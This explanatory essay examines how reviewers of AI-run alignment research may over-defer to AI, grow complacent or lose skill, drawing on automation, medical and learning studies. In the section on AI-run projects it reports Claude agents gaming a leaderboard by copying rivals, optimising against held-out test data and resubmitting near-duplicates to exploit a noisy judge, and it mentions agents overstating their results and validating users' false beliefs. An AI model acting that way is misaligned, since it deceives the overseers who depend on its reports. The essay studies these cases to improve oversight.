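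An AI that agrees too easily can also distort someone's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In the flagged cases, Claude rarely fabricated claims outright. More often, it validated what the user already believed, the user built on that, and the conversation escalated. Users rarely tested the belief against reality.

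In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, which they often said they regretted. Someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't know that anything went wrong, so they can't object to it. Reviewers' satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that an AI researcher was informing them well, and training on it could make the problem worse.

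Most of the worrying conversations were about subjects such as relationships and health, and technical conversations were less affected. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and mostly measured the potential for harm, so they could not follow one person's judgment over months. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

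### The case that people are hard to manipulate

We have good reasons to doubt that AI can easily talk people out of their judgment. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded METR, made an evolutionary argument for this doubt in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was current. Our ancestors probably benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection would have had a long time to remove any weakness that let a stranger easily change what someone did in important ways.

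Barnes also pointed to the weak record of deliberate persuasion. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. A later forum post reviewing research on manipulation also found weak effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in whether they comply. The reviewer thought AI "hyper-persuasion" of individuals was unlikely to be a serious threat yet.

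People may also become harder to persuade with practice. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, participants took a quiz while either Claude or another person tried to influence their answers. Claude was more persuasive overall, but its influence fell over successive rounds, while the human persuaders' influence held steady. Glickman and Sharot found the reverse. The results may differ because Claude openly argued for an answer, which gave people a reason to become suspicious, while the face-judging network only gave its verdict. If so, reviewers may get better at resisting an AI's arguments while still absorbing its habits.

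AI has improved at persuasion since Barnes wrote. Moody's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes research in which AI did better than both groups. But participants gave it an average of 14 minutes of sincere attention, which few people give to views they disagree with. Larger models also don't necessarily persuade better. Bocconi University describes a study in which fairly small open models rivalled frontier models and humans, though it left the effects of conversation and repetition for future research.

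Barnes applied the evolutionary argument only to short contact with people we don't trust, and was much less reassuring about long contact with a trusted assistant. Barnes imagined an assistant that is reliably right on everyday questions its user can already answer. The user starts to trust it on questions they can't check, then lets it filter what they read. Barnes compared the possible influence of such contact to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse. A reviewer who has spent years with an AI researcher is in much the same position, so the evolutionary argument gives little reason to think they are protected.

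The forum review made a similar exception and called for more research on long-term influence from AI companions. It also reported that people tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, and that knowing the correct answer does not reliably prevent this. The effect weakens with time but is still present after a month. This research mostly used isolated statements, and the effect is weaker for implausible claims and strongly held political beliefs. Still, a reviewer who reads "the standard honesty test" in report after report could plausibly come to trust the test without seeing the case for it.

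### What researchers notice in AI-run projects

The evidence closest to research review comes from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team gives research projects to groups of four to six Claude agents. A run usually lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions, ranked on a leaderboard that the agents can see. In August 2026 the team described three projects and compared the researchers' impressions with what they found when they looked more closely.

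Their main method was the "check-in", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working on. Another model then scored how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted.

In the first project, the agents tried to teach a model groups of made-up concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well, with every agent focused and doing valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor's. Another had started optimising directly against the test data that was supposed to be held back. A third had decided that the scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky result. The team thought the cheating was minor and hadn't spoiled the run, but said that subtle cheating is the most important kind to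 catch.

A researcher's impression could be too negative as well. For the third project, the team asked the agents to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions by talking to it. The agents mostly resubmitted the same essay to exploit noise in an AI judge's scores. When the team repeated the project, the researcher wrote the run off entirely. But the check-ins found stretches of real work, including by an agent that had restarted with an empty memory and begun collecting data from a forum for alignment researchers. (The main evidence in both runs was the share of code that Claude had contributed to a testing framework, which says little about anyone's opinions.)

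The agents' language also became harder to follow as the runs went on. For example, one late submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The team suspected that a researcher who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. The AI's summary would then partly reflect the researcher's own framing, supported by evidence the AI selected.

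The team chose these three examples to illustrate its points, so they can't show how often researchers get the wrong impression. The check-ins also depend on what the agents say about themselves, and the team warns that the agents could lie. No one tested whether the researchers became worse at judging later runs. The examples do show that professional alignment researchers can misread a run even when the full logs are available.

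Software developers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. This is risky in research. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four complete research projects and listed "implementation drift under execution pressure" among six recurring failures. A reviewer who approves a sensible plan may wrongly assume that the results came from the experiment it describes.

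Experts can recognize a weak AI-written paper despite its presentation. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the two papers the original authors rejected for Kirgis and colleagues scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what a publishable result requires.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Epoch AI's researchers could judge the agents' work against the human technique, an independent standard. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated what they had done.

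Epoch could judge how significant the claims were because it already knew how much improvement was possible. A reviewer who had only the write-up might have seen a new technique and a real gain, with no reason to suspect that a much better method existed. In most alignment research, nobody has a better answer to compare against, so the reviewer has to think of what the report left out.

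## Deference to an AI with a good track record

Finding what a report omits takes time, and a reviewer who found the last hundred reports sound has some reason to accept the next one without checking it. Everyone defers to reliable sources in this way, and a research programme that rechecked everything would make little progress.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

A check is worth doing if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that a result is flawed, L the loss if the flaw gets through, and C the cost of a check that always finds it. The reviewer should check when

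p × L > C

If a missed flaw costs 1,000 units and a check costs 5, checking pays as long as p is above 0.5%.

The reviewer has to estimate p from the AI researcher's record. Suppose they begin with a uniform prior, which treats every flaw rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then check n results and find them all sound. A flaw rate of p would produce that record with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging the possible rates, weighted by how well each one fits the record, gives the chance that the next result is flawed:

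∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimate starts at 50% and falls to about 8% after ten sound results. After 198 it is exactly 0.5%, and after 199 it drops below that, so the reviewer stops checking. Their judgment is as good as it was on the first day.

The higher the stakes, the longer the track record a reviewer needs before they stop checking an AI's work. If a missed flaw does 100,000 units of harm, the reviewer needs 19,999 sound results. An overall safety assessment has much higher stakes than a routine experiment, but a programme produces only one per generation of AI. Even ten correct assessments in a row would leave an estimated 8% chance that the next one is wrong. A good record can therefore justify skipping checks on routine work long before it justifies skipping them on the safety assessment.

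Checks also miss flaws. If a reviewer catches only half of them, 199 clean checks are compatible with a flaw rate of about 1%, twice as high as with perfect checks. But each further check is also worth half as much, so the reviewer should still stop at about the same point. They then accept twice as many flawed results as they would with perfect checks, and they won't realize this if they overestimate how many flaws their checks catch.

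### What the track record doesn't cover

The calculation assumes that the next result comes from the same source as the previous ones, which is often false in a research programme.

An AI's track record comes from work that somebody could check, such as code and experiments with clear outcomes. But reviewers have the strongest reason to defer on work they can't check. An AI researcher may have fixed 199 bugs correctly and still be wrong that an honesty test developed on small models will work on large ones. It may have no record on such questions for years, because nobody can score its answers.

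When Agent N+1 replaces Agent N, the old record is still relevant, but nobody knows how relevant. If the reviewer counts 200 old results as 20 new ones, the estimated flaw rate rises from 0.5% to 4.5%, and checking is worthwhile again. A reviewer who thinks of both versions as "the AI" may not adjust the estimate at all. Random checks would eventually reveal a problem, but slowly. If the new version's flaw rate is 5% and the reviewer checks one result in 20, they will find the first flaw after about 400 results on average. By then they will have accepted about 19 other flawed results.

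Results that a reviewer accepts without checking don't add to the AI's track record, though they may seem to. Suppose a reviewer checks 199 results, finds no flaws, and then accepts another 800 unchecked. Their estimate of the chance that the next result is flawed should stay at about 0.5%, unless flaws in the unchecked work would have come to light anyway. If they remember all 999 as successes, they will lower the estimate to 0.1%, a fivefold drop based on no new evidence.

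### Complacency in the cockpit

The calculation describes how a careful reviewer would defer, but experiments on automation suggest that people's attention lapses for other reasons too. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected far fewer of its failures than the others did.

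*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The constant system caught 14 of them for half its users and nine for the other half. Everyone knew it was imperfect. People with the variable system were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate for those with the constant system stayed low.

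The two constant groups did not differ significantly, although the groups were small. Automation that misses seven malfunctions every ten minutes has no good record to defer to, so the checking calculation can't explain why the people using it became inattentive. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a device early on if it always behaves the same way. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a later model that also casts doubt on the idea that people were just saving effort sensibly. In that model, the best pattern of checking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, and people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way.

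In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the system's reliability varied. A reviewer with one report to read may therefore be much less likely to miss errors than one who reads 40 while running a project. But the effect may not be the same size for reviewers, because reviewing research requires reasoning as well as the attention needed to watch gauges.

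### Feeling careful while checking less

People who use AI at work describe something similar. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately checked less because the task didn't matter much or they were in a hurry. Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't checked carefully, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Twelve interviews can't show how common either pattern is, and people can't report lapses they never noticed.

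The same researchers then had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a targeted check whose results could have exposed the defect. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

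A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can undo the effect of a failure.

### Research that confirms the AI's answer

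People can also defer to an AI after checking its answers thoroughly, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate.

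GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also had research guidelines written by GPT-4, so they could have done as well by accepting every answer. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less than when the answer was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer.

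If a layperson checks an AI's answer for 20 minutes and finds no contradiction, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right, since they might not recognise a contradiction. If reviewers rely on the same kind of check, the AI's track record will fill up with checks it would probably have passed even when it was wrong. Expert reviewers should do better, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to experts or to stronger forms of scalable oversight.

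They also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outscored both the model and people working alone. Participants might have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, so their higher scores might not be evidence of successful oversight.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 70. An AI scores 75 and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they guess. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the AI on the other 60, the pair scores 85, although nobody has evaluated any of the AI's answers. If the AI also got those 40 right, the person would add nothing to its score.

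The transcripts fit this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers, and people did best when they didn't consult the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on a reading test where people had too little time to read the story and so could rarely have known the answer themselves.

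### Losing "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a result is sound should be able to say so and send it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

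In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. Confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without in the experiment that measured it. The AI therefore displaced answers that some people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

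Paying ten cents for each correct answer and charging ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of questions, up from 2%. They also asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. Without AI, people facing the same payments declined 41% of questions. A final experiment displayed the advice automatically, and people still rarely declined.

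These participants had no previous experience with the AI that would have given them reason to trust it, so the experiments show how readily people accept an available answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, which is the more relevant case for reviewers. People would presumably find an AI with a long record of success at least as hard to doubt, but saying "I don't know" would also be less valuable when the AI's answer is usually right.

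### Which kinds of AI help lead to over-reliance

How much people defer also depends on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was better than people overall, but worse on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. On those sentences, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help.

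People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, or together with its confidence. On sentences that the AI got wrong, they then did worse than people working alone. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked better:

| Help from the AI | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
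| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The small gain in the last column was not statistically significant, but this kind of help did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts also avoided over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate either.

This suggests that reviewers should read the raw results before the AI researcher's conclusion. That reduces deference to the conclusion, but the AI still chooses which results to show.

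The benefit faded in a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice. Average accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so deferring to the AI could now do more harm. Quotations no longer improved performance on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone.

### From one session to months of review

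None of these experiments followed research reviewers for months. Recchia and colleagues' participants worked for several weeks, but on unrelated quiz questions. The experiments show that deference can begin within a single session, but not whether it then grows, levels off or declines as people learn where the AI tends to fail.

These studies also provide little evidence about whether the change lasts, and only a lasting change would count as corruption of judgment. The best clue comes from the 1992 simulation, where the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used the constant system improved, but still detected fewer malfunctions than those who had used the variable one. Twenty minutes is a very short follow-up, however. Reviewers who have only become less willing to object might recover quickly once they decide to be stricter. A habit of searching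 for confirmation would be harder to recover from, because it makes flawed and sound work look more alike.

### Should reviewers defer to a better judge?

If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, deferring to it may be correct. Philosophers have defended versions of this view. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists an expert's past record among the evidence a layperson can use to decide whom to trust. According to Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, deferring completely to an advisor means, roughly, believing what you expect the advisor would believe if they also had your extra evidence. Reviewers who defer completely to an AI therefore still have to account for any evidence they have that the AI lacks.

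But a reviewer's job differs from that of someone who just wants the right answer, because the programme already has the AI's opinion and needs to know whether a second look supports it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and doubts that their agreement makes the guru's view more credible. Likewise, a reviewer who accepts everything approves flawed and sound results alike, so the programme can't use that approval to tell them apart.

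A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if they judge independently. Suppose that 50 of an AI researcher's 1,000 results are flawed. A reviewer catches 30 of these but also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound results. The reviewer judges 88.5% of the results correctly, while someone who accepted every result would judge 95% correctly. But only 2.3% of the results the reviewer accepts are flawed, compared with 5% of all the results.

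If each missed flaw costs 1,000 units, catching 30 saves 30,000. Checking all the results costs 5,000 units, and if each false alarm costs another 50 to resolve, the 95 false alarms add 4,750. The programme then saves a net 20,250 units, but only if someone can investigate the flagged results and find out which are flawed.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives data on how much information people can add to an AI's judgments. It covers judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including tests for deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer in groups of three people working without help was right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Claude Sonnet. But on 12.7% of all items the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing whichever was right on each item would have raised accuracy to 78%.

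People lost much of this advantage when they got help from the AI. In one condition, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. Their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong on its own fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. Per 1,000 items, they would have corrected about 71 of Sonnet's errors instead of 127. With a different kind of help from Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes.

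There is still some reason to defer to the AI, because it is hard to know when the human is right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between human and AI answers. On average, even the best rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using whichever source was better overall. Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, where they sent people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's quotations.

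A programme might reasonably follow the AI's verdict on many questions where the AI and a reviewer disagree, but it can still ask for the reviewer's independent judgment first. If reviewers defer before giving one, the programme won't know there was a disagreement to investigate.

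## Loss of reviewing skill through disuse

Asking for a reviewer's independent judgment helps only if the reviewer can still form one. A reviewer who has forgotten how to check, or never learned, needs practice or training first.

Deskilling means losing an ability through disuse, or failing to acquire it because the AI does the work. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Someone who joins a safety team after AI researchers have taken over the debugging might never learn that skill, and the colleagues who could teach them may be out of practice.

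People also lose skills they no longer need. A programmer can safely forget the exact spelling of a command if the computer rejects misspelled ones. A test of unaided ability would still record this as a loss, so a programme has to decide which skills its reviewers need before it can interpret their scores.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Suppose an AI researcher reports that a new training method cut the share of a model's answers containing a false statement from 18% to 8%. The model's answers also got shorter, from about ten statements each to four. If every statement has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one false statement is

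1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% for the long answers

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 8% for the short ones

The experiment is confounded because the method may have produced the result by making the model briefer without making it any more honest.

To catch the problem, a reviewer has to think of the rival explanation, see that the experiment doesn't rule it out, and find the length of the answers in the logs or code. Reviewers can stay good at reading code by opening the files instead of relying on the AI's summary, and a course can teach them common confounds. But to suspect answer length in this particular experiment, they probably need to have run similar experiments and misread some of them. A reviewer who has only read finished reports has seen few experiments go wrong.

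### Less practice for a harder job

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in factories. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something unusual has happened, but the operator has lost skill over months of watching.

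Bainbridge argued that disuse harms knowledge as well as manual skill, because people more easily remember what they use often and because an operator's understanding of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practical exercises is therefore a poor substitute. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

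Research programmes may be in the same position today. Most experienced reviewers learned to do research before AI did much of it. Even if they review well, that is weak evidence that reviewers who start their careers several generations of AI later will too. Replacing reviewers could cause programmes to lose this experience faster.

Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task" because it is unclear which decision to accept when the operator and the system disagree.

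Not all of this applies to research review, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, while a reviewer can take a week, rerun the experiment and ask colleagues. But extra time helps less if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly a reviewer's skills would fade.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

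The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting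 for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres performed almost twice as many procedures in the second period. Two centres with high detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

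The doctors' results with AI also make the drop harder to interpret. They found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures in the second period, still below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have lowered the unaided rate in earlier trials, making AI look more helpful than it was. But if the later patients in this study had fewer adenomas, the second period's rates with and without AI would also be low. The detection rate doesn't measure the share of growths that doctors caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

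A later study in Norway did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The study measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
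|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect, if real, may therefore fade once people stop using AI. The Polish doctors might have become less attentive without losing their skill.

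A temporary lapse could still be a problem in a research programme, even though it would not count as corrupted judgment. Reviewers who work with AI researchers every week are more like the Polish doctors, because they never get a long break from the AI. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss. Only six experienced doctors took part, and the AI didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

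Other evidence from medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Four weeks of judging news with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

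The AI raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items, right after the AI conversations, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of that drop came from fake items, and participants still recognised real news as often as before. In review terms, their catch rate fell while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same. This is the pattern expected when a reviewer becomes less able rather than more lenient.

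Much of the loss may have been temporary, however. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions, and that tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI explains some of the larger drop. They had no comparison group working without AI, so they can't separate these explanations from boredom with the task. They had also excluded the items that the AI got wrong, so participants had little opportunity to practise catching its mistakes.

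Even so, the participants showed no sign of having learned to spot fakes, despite seeing the AI explain the right answers for a month.

### Learning a task while AI does it

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that people fail to acquire skills when AI does the practice for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without one. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

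The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This supports the idea that reviewers learn to find faults partly by dealing with faults in their own work.

How people used the AI seemed to matter too. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 24% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more capable or interested to begin with. The experiment also took only about an hour, so it doesn't show what people would know after months on the job.

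*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that they all attended one large school in Turkey and that the experiment covered four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others with a version designed to guide them without giving them the answers, and others without AI.

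The chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the guided tutor by 127%. But when students later took an exam without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The guided tutor largely avoided this harm, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it produced no statistically significant improvement on the exam. A school that looked only at practice grades would have thought both tools were helping students learn. A research programme could make the same mistake if it judged its reviewers only by the quality of the work they produce with AI.

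### Why AI agents might make the problem worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent can take many steps without asking for help, and it produces plans, messages and results faster than a person can properly review them. The person then relies on shortcuts and has fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives. As the agent improves, it needs human help less often, so people get less practice for the rare cases where it goes badly wrong.

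Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on people's approval could reinforce this. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions and follow a long plan as it unfolds. Agents are also changing faster than researchers can study their effects.

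Reviewers of finished research don't usually have to follow an agent in real time, so that part of the reply is weaker for them. But the rapid change still matters, because a reviewer may have just learned one AI's typical mistakes when the next one replaces it.

The argument depends heavily on studies of older automation and chatbots, and on people's own accounts of using agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on whether and where people's abilities decline. None of the studies discussed above followed reviewers of AI-made research for months. The colonoscopy studies lasted long enough, but recognising a growth on a screen is quite different from finding a flaw in an experiment.

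### Giving up skills that AI already has

Practising work that AI does well may waste a reviewer's time. In a letter responding to the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for growths could pay more attention to whether the camera has covered the whole bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

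This is a reasonable rule for many jobs. But a reviewer's job is to catch misleading work by the AI, so the exception covers most of what they do. A reviewer can safely give up a skill only if something other than the AI researcher would catch the resulting errors. The computer catches misspelled commands, and a proof-checking program catches invalid steps in a formal proof. Neither would detect that a model seems more honest because its answers are shorter.

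A second AI might notice confounds that the AI researcher missed. If it caught them more reliably than people and had different weaknesses from the AI researcher, human skill would matter less. But a programme would first have to establish that both are true, and that takes people who can recognise a confound that both AIs missed. People can also catch some errors that a more accurate AI misses, as Shi and colleagues found.

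Keeping a skill takes regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to regularly do the task they oversee without AI. For reviewers, this could mean designing and running a small experiment every few weeks. Testing reviewers without AI could then show whether the practice is working.

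The programme would also have to make sure that reviewers practised without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and they had much less reason to do so than a reviewer with a deadline.

### Learning to review from the AI

An AI researcher could also make up for some of the lost practice by teaching reviewers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which a purpose-built AI tutor outperformed active-learning classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit at many more universities.

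People may also learn from AI at work. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom used an AI that suggested replies. The AI raised the number of issues these agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and they kept some of this gain when it was temporarily unavailable. But after the less experienced Norwegian doctors stopped using AI, their detection rate was not significantly higher than before they started.

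The support agents may have learned because they got feedback. Tsipursky suggests that they could revise a reply, see how the customer reacted and apply what they learned in the next conversation, although nobody tested this explanation. Reviewers often get no such feedback. If they approve a confounded experiment, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

How an AI teaches probably matters too. In Rani and colleagues' study, people did better on their own at the start of sessions if their AI conversations included guiding questions, and worse if the AI gave the answer immediately. These were exploratory correlations, so the questions may not have caused the difference. Even if guiding questions help, a reviewer with 40 reports to read will be tempted to ask for the answer instead.

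An AI's teaching is unusually easy to check in mathematics, where many problems have answers that people can verify. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors approved the vast majority of an AI's draft messages without editing them, and discusses how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. Much of the evidence in an overall safety assessment cannot be verified in the same way.

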